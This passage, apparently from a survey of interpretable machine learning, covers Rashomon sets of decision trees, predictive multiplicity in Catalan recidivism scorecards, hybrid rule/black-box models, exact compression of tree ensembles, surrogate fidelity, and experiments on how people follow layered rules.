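To do this, SORTeD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a test. Suppose the subtrees on the left contribute 0.10 and 0.40 to the score and those on the right 0.10 and 0.32. Leaving aside the penalty, the best combination scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The next best combination must replace one of the two subtrees with the next one in its list, which gives 0.42 or 0.50. SORTeD returns the tree with 0.42 and keeps the other in a queue. It computes further subtrees only as needed.

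In its developers' tests, SORTeD was up to two orders of magnitude faster than TreeFARMS. On a biological data set with 1,484 records and 46 features, TreeFARMS took about three minutes and 10 gigabytes of memory for trees of depth 4, while SORTeD took less than a second and less than 1 gigabyte. At depth 5, SORTeD took 14 seconds, and TreeFARMS did not finish within the five-minute limit.

*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, June 2026) presents PRAXIS, which gives up the guarantee of completeness for more speed. For each possible test, a quick tree-building program completes the tree on both sides, and PRAXIS drops the test if the two scores together exceed the threshold. The quick program may overlook the best completion, so PRAXIS can drop a test that would have led to a good tree. To limit such losses, it searches one side again with a larger allowance whenever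 it finds a better subtree on the other.

The table shows some of the results for trees of depth 5, with a penalty of 0.02 and a margin of 3%. A dash means the method exceeded 90 hours or 200 gigabytes.

| Data set | Records | Features | PRAXIS | SORTeD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 s, 0.13 GB | 7 s, 0.16 GB | 65 s, 3.7 GB |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 s, 0.3 GB | 11 min, 1.1 GB | 9 min, 28 GB |
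| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 s, 0.25 GB | 18 h, 14 GB | – |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 s, 0.28 GB | 34 h, 22 GB | – |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 min, 22 GB | – | – |

SORTeD's advantage over TreeFARMS was less consistent here than in its developers' own tests. TreeFARMS finished on only four of the 24 data sets in Heile and colleagues' main comparison, but it was faster than SORTeD on three of those four.

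On the 22 data sets where an exact method finished, PRAXIS recovered at least 98.4% of the complete set on average. With the penalty of 0.02, it recovered the complete set on 20 of the 22. The share is unknown for the two data sets where no exact method finished, including Higgs, because there is no complete set to compare with.

A builder who wants one good tree can ignore a gap of 1% or 2%, because they can check every tree PRAXIS returns against the threshold. But an auditor who wants to show that *no* good tree avoids a certain feature needs the complete set, because a missing tree could be one that avoids it.

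### Choosing a model that meets a further requirement

Once a bank has the set of trees, it can apply requirements that would be hard to build into the search. For example, it could remove every tree in which a missed payment helps an applicant, then choose the best remaining tree. SORTeD can also score the trees on a second measure, such as the difference between two groups in the share of deserving cases a tree approves. In one experiment it did this for the ten million most accurate trees, which lets a user see how much accuracy they would lose with each reduction in the difference.

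In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) tried this kind of selection on RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate who will return to prison. Their models are scorecards with whole-number weights, not trees. They required that progress in rehabilitation can only lower a person's risk score. They then took the scorecards within one percentage point of their most accurate ones and looked for those with the smallest differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

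An external audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with boosted trees. Tested on 1,881 people released in 2019, the scorecards were about as accurate as the boosted trees even before the search for fairer ones. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy for people who returned to prison and for people who did not, was 70.0%, compared with 70.7% for the boosted trees. The largest difference between groups in the rate of false alarms was 2.5 percentage points for the scorecards and 11.4 for the boosted trees.

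The search for fairer scorecards reduced the largest difference in either error rate to 5 points. Before the search, the difference in missed cases averaged 5.9 points, so the improvement on new people was small. The solver ran out of time before it could prove any scorecard optimal, so better ones may exist within the margin.

### Testing whether a feature matters in every good model

A feature can be important in one tree and absent from another that is just as accurate. Xin and colleagues therefore calculated each feature's importance in every tree in the set and reported the lowest and highest values. A high minimum means that every good tree relies heavily on the feature, while a low maximum means that no good tree relies on it much.

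In data on who would accept a coupon for a bar, the two features that record how often someone goes to bars had by far the highest minimum and maximum importance across the good trees. They are the most important features in all of those trees. In the Florida data, features about earlier offenses had high maximum importance, which shows only that some good trees depend on them heavily.

An auditor could use this to test a bank's claim that it needs applicants' postcodes to predict defaults accurately. A single tree within the margin that never uses a postcode would refute the claim. It would be weaker evidence that the bank can do without the information in postcodes, since the tree may use other features that carry the same information.

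The complete set of trees isn't always needed to tell roughly which features matter most. In tests on 29 data sets, SORTeD's developers compared the five most important features in the top 100 trees with those in the top 10,000. The two selections overlapped strongly on 26 data sets, but on only 19 when the best tree alone replaced the top 100. The full ranking of features was less stable, with good agreement on 17 data sets for the top 100 trees and on five for the best tree alone.

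### People whose outcome depends on the choice of model

If one model refuses an applicant and an equally accurate one would approve them, the applicant has a reason to doubt the decision. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls this a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase from earlier work. The Rashomon set makes it possible to identify these applicants before anyone decides their cases.

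Singh and Castillo collected 78 scorecards with similar accuracy and similar differences between groups. All 78 agreed on about 70% of the people released in 2019. For the other 30%, the prediction depended on which scorecard the prison service used. Even for these people, a large majority of the scorecards often gave the same prediction, so two scorecards picked at random agreed on a random person released that year 91% of the time.

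That agreement is much higher than the minimum possible. Singh and Castillo derived a formula for the lowest possible agreement among any group of models with a given error rate. It shows that 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people could agree with one another as little as 54% of the time. The real scorecards agreed more because they tended to be wrong about the same people. Most of the conflicts concerned people close to the threshold between high and low risk. Other studies have found more severe conflicts, including on the Florida data. Singh and Castillo suggest that their additional requirements may have reduced conflicts by excluding some of the more unusual models.

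*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) recommends handling contested cases in medicine by having several models vote, and abstaining when they disagree too much. This reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy, but the voting models form an ensemble, which is again difficult to explain. Singh and Castillo instead give each person the lowest risk score that any of the scorecards assigns, on the principle that doubt should favor the defendant.

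Compared with a single scorecard, this policy wrongly flagged fewer of the people who did not return to prison (28% rather than 43%), but it missed more of those who did (31% rather than 17%). Balanced accuracy hardly changed, at 70.6%.

However, the policy adds a layer that makes explanations more complicated for people classified as high-risk, who have the most cause to ask for one. One scorecard is enough to explain why a person counts as low-risk. A person counts as high-risk only if all 78 scorecards classify them that way, so a sufficient reason has to hold under every scorecard.

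### Many reasons for one decision

Models can reach the same decision for different reasons. Suppose two trees in the bank's set both reject a 23-year-old with a missed payment. One rejects everyone with a missed payment, and the other rejects everyone under 25. The applicant would have got the loan with a clean record under the first tree, or by waiting two years under the second.

The bank would probably rather send the first letter. It can do so truthfully if it uses the first tree, even if it picked that tree because of the letter. The critics worry that an organization with many good models to choose from can also choose among many respectable reasons for its decisions. *X Hacking* (2024) describes how to automate this abuse with a program that searches for accurate models whose explanations support a conclusion chosen beforehand, such as that decisions were not biased against a protected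 group. Tools that automatically try many models can have this effect without anyone intending it.

Models that usually make the same predictions can still make them for different reasons. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models with nearly identical performance can give conflicting explanations of the same decision. The Catalan scorecards usually agreed about people, but their weights varied widely, so two could give a person the same risk level for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this *decision-basis multiplicity*. It warns that for black boxes, differences between calculated explanations do not prove that the models work differently. With rule models, an auditor can compare the reasons directly.

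Some of the conflicts are only apparent. Suppose the bank that requires a job and a mortgage refuses an applicant who has neither. Under the tree that checks for a job first, the reason given is the lack of a job, while under the other it is the lack of a mortgage. The two trees make the same decision for every applicant, so both reasons are sufficient under either tree. Removing duplicate models and listing all the sufficient reasons resolves such cases, but not the case of the 23-year-old, whose two trees follow different policies.

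Defenders of Rashomon sets reply that the bank has this freedom to choose whether or not anyone computes the set. A bank that trains a single tree still chooses the features, the depth and the penalty, and outsiders never see what the alternatives would have been. Publishing the set and the selection rule would let them see those alternatives. The rule might be to take all trees within 5% of the best, keep those in which a missed payment never helps the applicant, and use the one with the smallest difference in refusals between age groups. Anyone could check that the rule selects the bank's tree. They could also count how many of the other trees would have refused the 23-year-old, and how many of those would have done so without considering age.

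Nobody can read thousands of trees, but they can be summarized. *VAR* (2025) mentions TimberTrek, an interactive chart for browsing a Rashomon set of decision trees. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* describes *hacking intervals*, which give the range of a statistic over all the good models. For example, a letter could tell an applicant that estimates of the risk of default from the good models range from 15% to 40%, instead of reporting one model's 30%.

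Publication works only if the bank fixes its selection rule before it sees the results. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) found that even with extensive access to the system, it can be impossible to tell selective explanations from ordinary variation afterwards. Reproducing a stated procedure does not prove that the organization followed it or that it never considered others. A bank could likewise try twenty selection rules and publish the one that picks the tree it wanted. It would therefore have to register the rule in advance, along with the margin, penalty, depth and candidate features, because changing any of these can add or remove inconvenient trees. To confirm that the published set is complete, an auditor would also have to recompute it from the training records, which the bank can't simply publish because they contain borrowers'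 personal data.

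## Rules joined to a black box, and ensembles reduced to rules

A bank that already runs a large tree ensemble and doesn't want to swap it for a single readable tree can still make the system easier to inspect. It can put rules in front of the ensemble, so that the ensemble decides only the cases the rules don't cover, or it can condense the ensemble into fewer rules or one tree.

### How a hybrid model divides the cases

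Every hybrid model needs a *gate*, which sends each case either to the readable part or to the black box. The gate could be a separate formula, but in the hybrids described here the rules also serve as the gate. If no rule applies to a case, it goes to the black box.

Transparency is the share of cases that the readable part of a hybrid model decides. In *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019), it ranges from zero for a black box to one for a stand-alone readable model.

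*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) introduced Hybrid Rule Sets, an early method that uses one set of rules for positive decisions, another for negative ones, and a black box for cases the rules don't cover. A single score combines accuracy, simplicity and transparency (the share of cases the rules decide). Ferry and colleagues found transparency hard to control this way. On census data it jumped from 0 to about 0.5 as they raised its weight in the score, and runs with identical settings gave different results because the search is partly random. Their own method, HybridCORELS, extends the CORELS search for decision lists and lets the user set a minimum transparency. If the minimum is 70%, the search considers only lists that decide at least 70% of the training cases.

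### Which part to train first

If the black box is trained first, its predictions on the training data are fixed when the search for rules begins. The search can then place rules where they do as well as the black box, or where they correct its mistakes. A bank that already has an ensemble can add rules this way without retraining it.

When the rules are learned first, the search looks for a list that handles the easier cases well. The black box then trains on all the records, with extra weight on those the rules don't cover. In most of the HybridCORELS experiments, a mistake on an uncovered case counted about 2.7 times as much as one on a covered case. Specializing the black box this way raised its accuracy by up to 2.27 percentage points. When the rules leave few cases uncovered, too much specialization can make the black box fit chance patterns in them.

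The order of training also affects what the certificate of optimality covers. If the black box is trained first, the list is optimal only for that black box, so the proof no longer holds once the bank retrains it. If the rules are trained first, the proof holds for any later black box, but it assumes that the black box will be right wherever that is possible. Training both parts together with a guarantee for the whole remains an open problem.

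### How many cases the rules can take over

Ferry and colleagues tested both orders on three tasks: predicting new offenses among 6,150 Florida defendants, high incomes among 48,842 people in the 1994 US census, and employment among 203,358 people in Texas in 2018. Their black boxes were random forests and two kinds of boosted trees.

On the two census tasks, rules could decide about 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy compared with the black box alone. The table shows one model from each method on the employment data, all with boosted trees as the black box. Companion Rule Lists, another earlier method, lets the user insert the black box after any line of a list, so a list of three rules yields three hybrids.

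| Method | Trained first | Rules | Transparency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Rule Sets | Black box | 2 | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| Companion Rule Lists | Black box | 5 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS | Black box | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS | Rules | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |

These models were chosen for having the highest test accuracy among those with a transparency between 60% and 80%, so their accuracies are slightly overstated. The differences among the last three are also too small to support much of a conclusion from one split of the data. Across the full range of transparency, both versions of HybridCORELS matched or beat the older methods, except that the rules-first version fell behind on the employment data above about 85% transparency.

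On the Florida data, rules-first hybrids at intermediate levels of transparency were consistently more accurate than the black box alone. One hybrid put three rules in front of a random forest. The rules decided 42.7% of the cases, and the hybrid as a whole classified 68.1% of all cases correctly.

Ferry and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect such a "sweet spot". A model that colors each square of a 36-square grid black or white can produce 2³⁶ patterns, or about 69 billion. If the 16 squares in the middle are colored in four blocks of four, each a single color, only 24 choices remain, which allow 2²⁴ patterns, or about 17 million. With fewer patterns to choose from, a learner is less likely to pick a wrong one that happens to fit the training data. But the more cases the rules take, the fewer are left to train the black box. The formula therefore gives the lowest risk of a large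 error at some intermediate level of transparency. That level rises with the amount of training data and falls as the black box becomes more complex.

They advise practitioners to take the calculated values "with a grain of salt". The formula gives only a loose upper limit on the risk and assumes that some hybrid of the chosen kind makes no errors. It also becomes uninformative when transparency is 0 or 1, so it can't prove that a hybrid beats a pure black box. Only experiments can show whether a sweet spot exists for a particular task.

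### The applicants who get no rule

Suppose the bank's rules decide 700 of 1,000 applications and a black box decides the other 300. The rules decide 640 of the 800 applications from people with permanent jobs and 60 of the 200 from seasonal workers. Transparency is therefore 70% overall, but 80% for permanent employees and 30% for seasonal workers. Seasonal workers make up a fifth of all applicants and almost half of those without a readable reason.

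An imbalance like this can arise without anyone intending it. A learner needs enough past cases to support a rule, so people with unusual combinations of features are less likely to match one. The HybridCORELS experiments used only candidate rules that applied to at least 1% of the records, and kept only the most widely applicable when there were too many. A rules-first search also leaves difficult cases to the black box by design. The 300 will probably include many borderline applicants, who have good grounds to contest a refusal.

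The six-rule employment model in the table is a real example. In order, its rules are:

1. If disabled and in the oldest age band, predict not employed.
2. Else if male and the householder's spouse, predict employed.
3. Else if in the oldest age band and native, predict not employed.
4. Else if in the oldest age band and female, predict not employed.
5. Else if the householder and not disabled, predict employed.
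6. Else if holding a bachelor's degree, predict employed.

A householder's husband always matches one of these rules, but a householder's wife matches none unless she is in the oldest age band or has a bachelor's degree. Younger householders match rule 5 if they have no disability, while those with a disability need the degree to match a rule. Sex and disability therefore affect whether people get a readable reason, which the overall transparency figure of 70.1% doesn't show. An auditor should ask for each group's transparency separately.

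If the bank's black box is a tree ensemble of moderate size, a logic solver may be able to compute sufficient reasons for its decisions on the 300 applicants whom no rule covers. Ferry and colleagues suggest that a committee of experts could check the opaque decisions, which becomes more practical as transparency rises.

### Selecting and reweighting rules from an ensemble

Every path in a decision tree is a rule, so a tree ensemble already contains rules, usually far too many to read. RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu introduced in 2008, selects a few of them and gives them new weights. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, describe how it works:

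1. Grow a collection of trees.
2. Turn the path to every node, not only to the end points, into a rule. A tree with eight end points has 14 nodes below its root, so 100 such trees give up to 1,400 rules.
3. Treat each rule as a yes-or-no feature and add the original features.
4. Fit a regression that penalizes the size of the weights, which reduces some of them to exactly zero. Drop those terms.

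The prediction is a starting value plus the weights of the remaining rules that apply. Suppose the bank's model starts at −0.5, adds 0.9 for a job and a mortgage, subtracts 1.2 for a missed payment, and adds 0.7 for a missed payment with a guarantor. It approves totals above zero. Nora, the applicant with all four features, gets −0.5 + 0.9 − 1.2 + 0.7 = −0.1 and is refused. The missed payment lowers her total by 0.5, because it subtracts 1.2 but also makes the guarantor rule apply, which adds 0.7. When rules overlap like this, even a short model's weights are easy to misread, and someone might tell Nora that the missed payment lowered her total by 1.2.

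RuleFit recalculates the weights, so it produces a new model that may decide some cases differently from the ensemble. A builder who trains the new model on repayment records can use it in place of the ensemble and judge it by its accuracy. Training it on the ensemble's own predictions instead gives only an approximate description of the ensemble.

### Richer conditions, fewer rules

Some rule ensembles are long because their conditions are too simple for the pattern in the data. Body-mass index, for example, is weight divided by the square of height. To approximate "a body-mass index of 30 or more" with separate limits on weight and height, a model needs a series of rules, one for each range of heights.

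*Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles* (Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2025) allows *oblique* conditions, which compare a weighted sum of a few features with a threshold. Its algorithm adds rules one at a time and adds another feature to a condition only if this clearly improves predictions on held-out data. In one example, it separates genuine from forged banknotes using the variance and skewness of an image. The ordinary version has two rules with four conditions in total, while the oblique version has one rule with one condition: 2.81 × variance + 1.5 × skewness ≥ −0.28.

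They measured size as the number of rules, plus the number of conditions, plus the number of times a feature occurs in a condition. The table compares ordinary and oblique ensembles on the five classification tasks. The first two columns of figures show the size each needed to reach the same average loss on new data. The last two show error rates when both had the same size limit.

| Data set | Size, ordinary | Size, oblique | Error, ordinary | Error, oblique |
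|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 32 | 13 | 9% | 5% |
| Banknotes | 30 | 6 | 9% | 1% |
| Voice | 17 | 6 | 7% | 4% |
| Magic | 43 | 19 | 24% | 20% |
| Liver | 37 | 18 | 35% | 36% |

Oblique ensembles were also smaller on all five regression tasks. Their size fell from 43 to 9 for red wine quality, but only from 25 to 20 for car prices.

*Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up on 14 data sets, had more mixed results. When the target was to cut the loss by a quarter compared with a model without rules, a new version of the oblique method needed the smallest model on seven data sets, and ordinary conditions needed the smallest on five. The oblique method's advantage was clearer when the target was a cut of three quarters. On the banknote data, ordinary conditions needed a model of size 3 for the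 easier target and 35 for the harder one, while oblique conditions needed size 5 for both. The paper also reports that picking rules from a ready-made pool, as RuleFit does, tends to give a worse balance of accuracy and simplicity than fitting the rules one at a time.

In the follow-up, the researchers converted the measurements in US health-survey data to logarithms, and the algorithm found a condition equivalent to body-mass index, an intermediate concept doctors know by name. Other conditions have no such meaning. For example, one rule for Californian house prices applies if 0.52 × income + 0.01 × the age of the houses + 0.27 × bedrooms − latitude − 0.98 × longitude is at least 84.02. Behzadimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that their measure reflects the memory needed to store a model more than the effort of working through it, and that weighted sums are considerably harder for people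 than simple thresholds. They suggest limiting the weights to small whole numbers, as on a scorecard.

### Replacing an ensemble without changing any decision

Some methods guarantee that the shorter model decides every possible case exactly as the original does. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) converts a forest into one tree. The forest's thresholds divide the space of possible cases into boxes, and the vote is the same for every case in a box. The algorithm uses dynamic programming to find the smallest tree that gives the forest's answer in every box.

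The bank's weighted vote can also be rewritten exactly as a decision tree. The tree tests for a missed payment first and a mortgage second, then for a job or a guarantor where they matter. Nora's path runs through missed payment, mortgage, job and guarantor to approval. People can follow the tree without adding up weights, but its eight end points amount to eight rules, compared with three rules and a default in the vote, and Nora's rule has one more condition than a sufficient reason needs.

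The increase was much larger for real forests. Vidal and colleagues trained forests of ten trees, with at most eight end points per tree, on six data sets. The table gives the average number of end points and the accuracy on new cases.

| Data set | Forest | Exact tree, fewest levels | Exact tree, fewest end points | Pruned tree | Accuracy: forest and exact trees | Accuracy: pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
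| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| FICO credit | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Average | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 | 80.4% | 80.3% |

Even the large trees make single decisions easier to explain. The shallowest exact trees had 9.3 levels on average, so a letter explaining a decision would need about nine conditions at most. Checking a stated reason is also fast for a tree but not for a forest. The slow computation is done only once, when the forest is converted. For the breast-cancer forests, it took 39 seconds on average to minimize the levels and 23 minutes to minimize the end points. A faster version still guarantees identical decisions but not the smallest tree,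 and its trees had about 20% more end points.

Many branches of an exact tree deal with combinations that never occur, such as a pregnant man. To produce the pruned trees in the table, Vidal and colleagues took the exact trees with the fewest levels and removed every test that had no training cases on one side. A pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training record, but it can differ on combinations absent from that data. Agreement is therefore not guaranteed for applicants unlike anyone in the bank's files, who are also the least likely to match a rule in a hybrid model.

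Other exact methods keep the ensemble but make it smaller. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) removes redundant trees from boosted ensembles and reweights the rest so that no prediction changes. *PINE* (2026) compresses further by guaranteeing identical predictions only for inputs that resemble the data. McTavish and colleagues merge trees that always produce the same output, add up their weights, and rewrite each remaining tree in its shortest form. This preserves the predicted probabilities as well as the decisions.

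The method took less than a second per ensemble on ensembles of up to 100 boosted trees. It kept 20% of the end points on the Florida data, 78% on FICO's credit data and 97% on a breast-cancer data set. The breast-cancer measurements include the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nucleus. Some trees differ only for impossible combinations of the three, and the method has to preserve those differences. Even on the Florida data, about a quarter of the trees remained, so the result was still a weighted vote.

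### Surrogates and how closely they match

A *surrogate* is a readable model that approximates a black box, which still makes the decisions. The simplest way to build one is to record the black box's outputs for many cases and train a decision tree on them. *Fidelity* is the share of cases in which the two models agree.

Accuracy is weak evidence of fidelity. On the COMPAS data, the forest and the pruned tree were each wrong in 34% of cases. Two yes-or-no models with that error rate could agree about everyone, or disagree about as many as 68% of people if they never made the same mistake. A difference in accuracy gives only the minimum rate of disagreement. On the breast-cancer data, accuracy fell by 0.7 points after pruning, so the pruned tree and the forest must have disagreed in at least 0.7% of test cases.

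Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 ways of summarizing random forests on 67 data sets and 11 simulations, and none was best for every purpose. For forests that predict a number, SLIM generally gave the closest match. It is a tree with a small linear formula at each end point. For classification, inTrees gave the best overall results on real data. It takes rules from the forest's paths, shortens them and arranges them in a decision list. Because it chooses rules by how well they predict the real outcomes, they may not closely match the forest's predictions.

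The ranking changed when the summaries were compared on whether they use the same variables as the forest. In the classification simulations, the forest's most typical tree was the closest match. The choice of variables matters because the bank's stated reasons depend on it. Where age can stand in for time in the job, a surrogate that tests age may reproduce nearly all the decisions of a forest that tests time in the job. The bank would then tell a refused applicant that she was too young, when the forest never used her age.

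One typical tree may miss patterns that occur elsewhere in a random forest, so *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (2026) groups similar trees and represents each group by one tree. On real data, small ensembles of trees taken from the forest generally had higher fidelity than ensembles of newly built trees, but the newly built trees had fewer end points.

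A low rule count can also hide layering. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) found that RuleCOSI+, which condenses ensembles into decision lists, produced the fewest rules on many data sets but needed more conditions per decision than other methods. This measure counts the conditions in the rule that fired and in all the rules above it, then averages over the cases. Each rule in the bank's decision list has two conditions, but if all sixteen profiles are equally common, the average decision uses 4.75 conditions.

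High fidelity may not help the people who most need an explanation. If the bank refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 90% but explains none of the refusals. A surrogate can also make a system look better than it is. An auditor should therefore ask for separate fidelity figures for refused applicants and for each group of applicants. Before the bank sends a reason taken from a surrogate, it can run a solver on the ensemble to check whether the stated conditions guarantee the decision.

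## Experiments on how well people follow layered rules

Most of the methods described so far are designed to keep the number of rules or conditions small, on the assumption that people follow short models more easily. A smaller body of research tests this assumption. Researchers measure simulatability by showing participants a set of rules, asking questions that the rules answer, and recording how long people take and how often they are right.

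### Meals and medicine for aliens

The most detailed experiments on layering come from a group based mainly at Harvard University. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) told participants that a machine learning system had learned what various aliens like to eat. Each question showed a few observations about one alien, a decision set describing its preferences, and a recommended meal. The participant had to say whether the meal suited the alien. A second version had the same logical structure but replaced the aliens with patients who had symptoms, and the meals with drugs.

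Nobody has prior knowledge of alien tastes, so participants had to rely on the rules. Each question also introduced a new alien with new rules, so what people had learned from the last alien was of no use. The researchers wrote the decision sets by hand, which let them vary one property at a time:

- *Length*: 2, 6 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each conclusion.
- *Intermediate concepts*: between one and five. A concept either had a name and a line of its own, or the rules wrote out its definition wherever they needed it.
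- *Repetition*: the conditions that held for the alien appeared between one and five times in the set.

One concept, "windy", applied if the alien was checking the news or coughing. A later line gave the alien's preferences for a windy weekend. In the written-out form, that line would mention the news and the coughing directly. Participants needed every concept in the set to reach the answer.

The researchers recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and told them to aim for accuracy first and speed second. They analyzed the answers of 452 people. Almost all of the others had failed the practice questions.

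In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiments with 900 recruits, of whom they kept 367. The sets now had 2, 5 or 10 lines, or 1, 3 or 5 concepts, or 2 to 5 repetitions. Besides verifying a recommendation, participants did two other tasks. In the *simulation* task, they chose a suitable meal or drug themselves. In the *counterfactual* task, they saw a recommendation and a change to one observation, and said whether the change would make a good recommendation bad or a bad one good.

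The table shows how many seconds each change added to the average time for a correct answer.

| Change | Recipes, 2018 | Medicine, 2018 | Recipes, 2019 | Medicine, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more repetition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

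An additional concept slowed people down more than an additional line in all four columns. Lage and colleagues conclude that intermediate concepts matter most, then length, then repetition. Their own data support this ranking better than the 2018 data do. In their data, going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. In the 2018 data, the same increase in concepts added 34 seconds with recipes and 18 with medicine, while the increase in lines added 30 and 26. Ten lines therefore slowed people down about as much as five concepts in that first study.

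In 2019, concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings, length in only one, and repetition in neither. According to the paper's text, the effect of length was significant in the recipe setting, but the figures in its table point to the medical setting.

Lage and colleagues suggest that designers should worry less about overlap between rules, which Lakkaraju and colleagues penalize, and more about length and new concepts. This advice is only about how hard the rules are to read, not about whether the rule that fired is a sufficient reason for the decision.

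Accuracy hardly changed with any kind of complexity, probably because participants took more time on harder questions. In the 2018 study, the two exceptions were in the medical setting, where accuracy fell slightly as sets got longer and rose slightly as they contained more concepts. Narayanan and colleagues mention that new concepts might force people to concentrate, but their experiments could not test this.

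The type of question made a clearer difference. In the 2019 experiment on length, participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer on a counterfactual question than on a simulation, and their odds of answering correctly were less than a quarter as high. The simulation was somewhat easier by design, since any suitable meal or drug counted as correct. Still, Nora would ask a counterfactual question about her missed payment, and an auditor would ask one to find out whether an applicant's sex affects the decision.

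### A name or a longer line

Participants in both studies were faster when the rules wrote the concepts out instead of naming them, and they tended to find the written-out versions easier to use. The researchers had expected named concepts to help. A definition breaks a complicated condition into smaller steps, and psychologists have long known that people remember more when they can group items into familiar units. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

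Naming concepts slowed people down partly because each named concept adds a line. The sets contained three concepts on average, so naming them added three lines. At the rates in the table, three more lines would take 10 or 11 seconds in the 2018 study, most of the 12 to 15 seconds that naming added. In the 2019 study, they would take only three or four of the 8 to 13 seconds added. This estimate is rough, since a written-out concept also makes other lines longer, but it suggests that looking up a definition takes more effort than reading one more line. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the set harder to scan, or that people prefer one long line to two short ones.

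Named concepts also had little chance to be useful in these experiments. Each concept appeared only twice after its definition, according to the technical report on the 2019 experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Every question had a new alien, so participants had to learn the concepts from scratch each time, unlike a loan officer who learns the bank's definition of "stable income" once and uses it every day.

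The names didn't help either, because someone who knows what "windy" means still can't guess that it covers aliens who are coughing or checking the news. The definition of "stable income", by contrast, is close to what a loan officer would expect.

### Concepts that readers recognize

In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues used family relations to test intermediate concepts under more favorable conditions. Their participants were 78 cognitive science students in Germany who had all taken a course in Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. The researchers defined the *comprehensibility* of a program as how accurately, on average, people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly.

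The students worked with four programs, each defining one family relation. Each program had two versions. One used only "mother" and "father", and the other added the intermediate concept "parent", which covers both. The effect of this addition on the number of rules varied between programs.

| Relation | Rules without the concept | Rules with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 |
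| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 |

Without the concept of a parent, the program for great-grandparents has to list every combination of mothers and fathers over three generations. With it, one rule defines a great-grandparent as a parent of a parent of a parent, and two more define a parent.

Each student saw the added concept in two of the four programs. This concept was always called p1, and the relation the program defined was called p, so students had to work out what both meant. For some students, "mother" and "father" were also labelled q1 and q2. The students answered seven questions about each program, for example whether the relation held between two named people in a family tree. They also had to suggest a meaningful name for the relation, either before or after answering.

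Comprehension was better when the new concept made the program more compact, and also when students could match a relation to one they already knew. Anonymous labels affected comprehension too, in addition to the program's complexity. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students in London, about a third made notes on their question sheets. Some wrote down names for the relations before answering, without being asked.

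The evidence linking naming a relation to understanding it is partly correlational, and better students may be better at both. But the students' notes suggest that people look for a familiar meaning when given an unnamed concept.

Schmid and colleagues also found that students who studied a program for longer tended to answer fewer questions correctly. The researchers had predicted that a long inspection time would be a sign of confusion. Their finding gives some support to using response times in the Harvard experiments, where accuracy varied too little to be informative.

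The two groups of experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results. Everyone knows the concept "parent", and using it cut one program from eight rules to three. The students could use it for seven questions in a row. The aliens' concepts had arbitrary meanings, saved little text and were used for a single question. The students also had training in logic, which most of the online participants probably lacked. Neither study varied these factors separately. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether written-out concepts remain easier when the concept is familiar or occurs more often.

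If familiarity matters most, concepts that algorithms invent are at a disadvantage because they have labels like conj_0. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using language models to name them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also describes language models as a promising source of names and definitions. It warns, however, that a logic program has to check whether a proposed concept is consistent and explains the examples, and even a concept that passes may not correspond to anything real.

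A plausible name can also do harm. Suppose an algorithm has built a concept from postcode and phone model, and a language model names it "stable income" because the concept tends to hold for people with steady jobs. The name would make the rules easier to read, but an auditor who trusted it might not check the definition.

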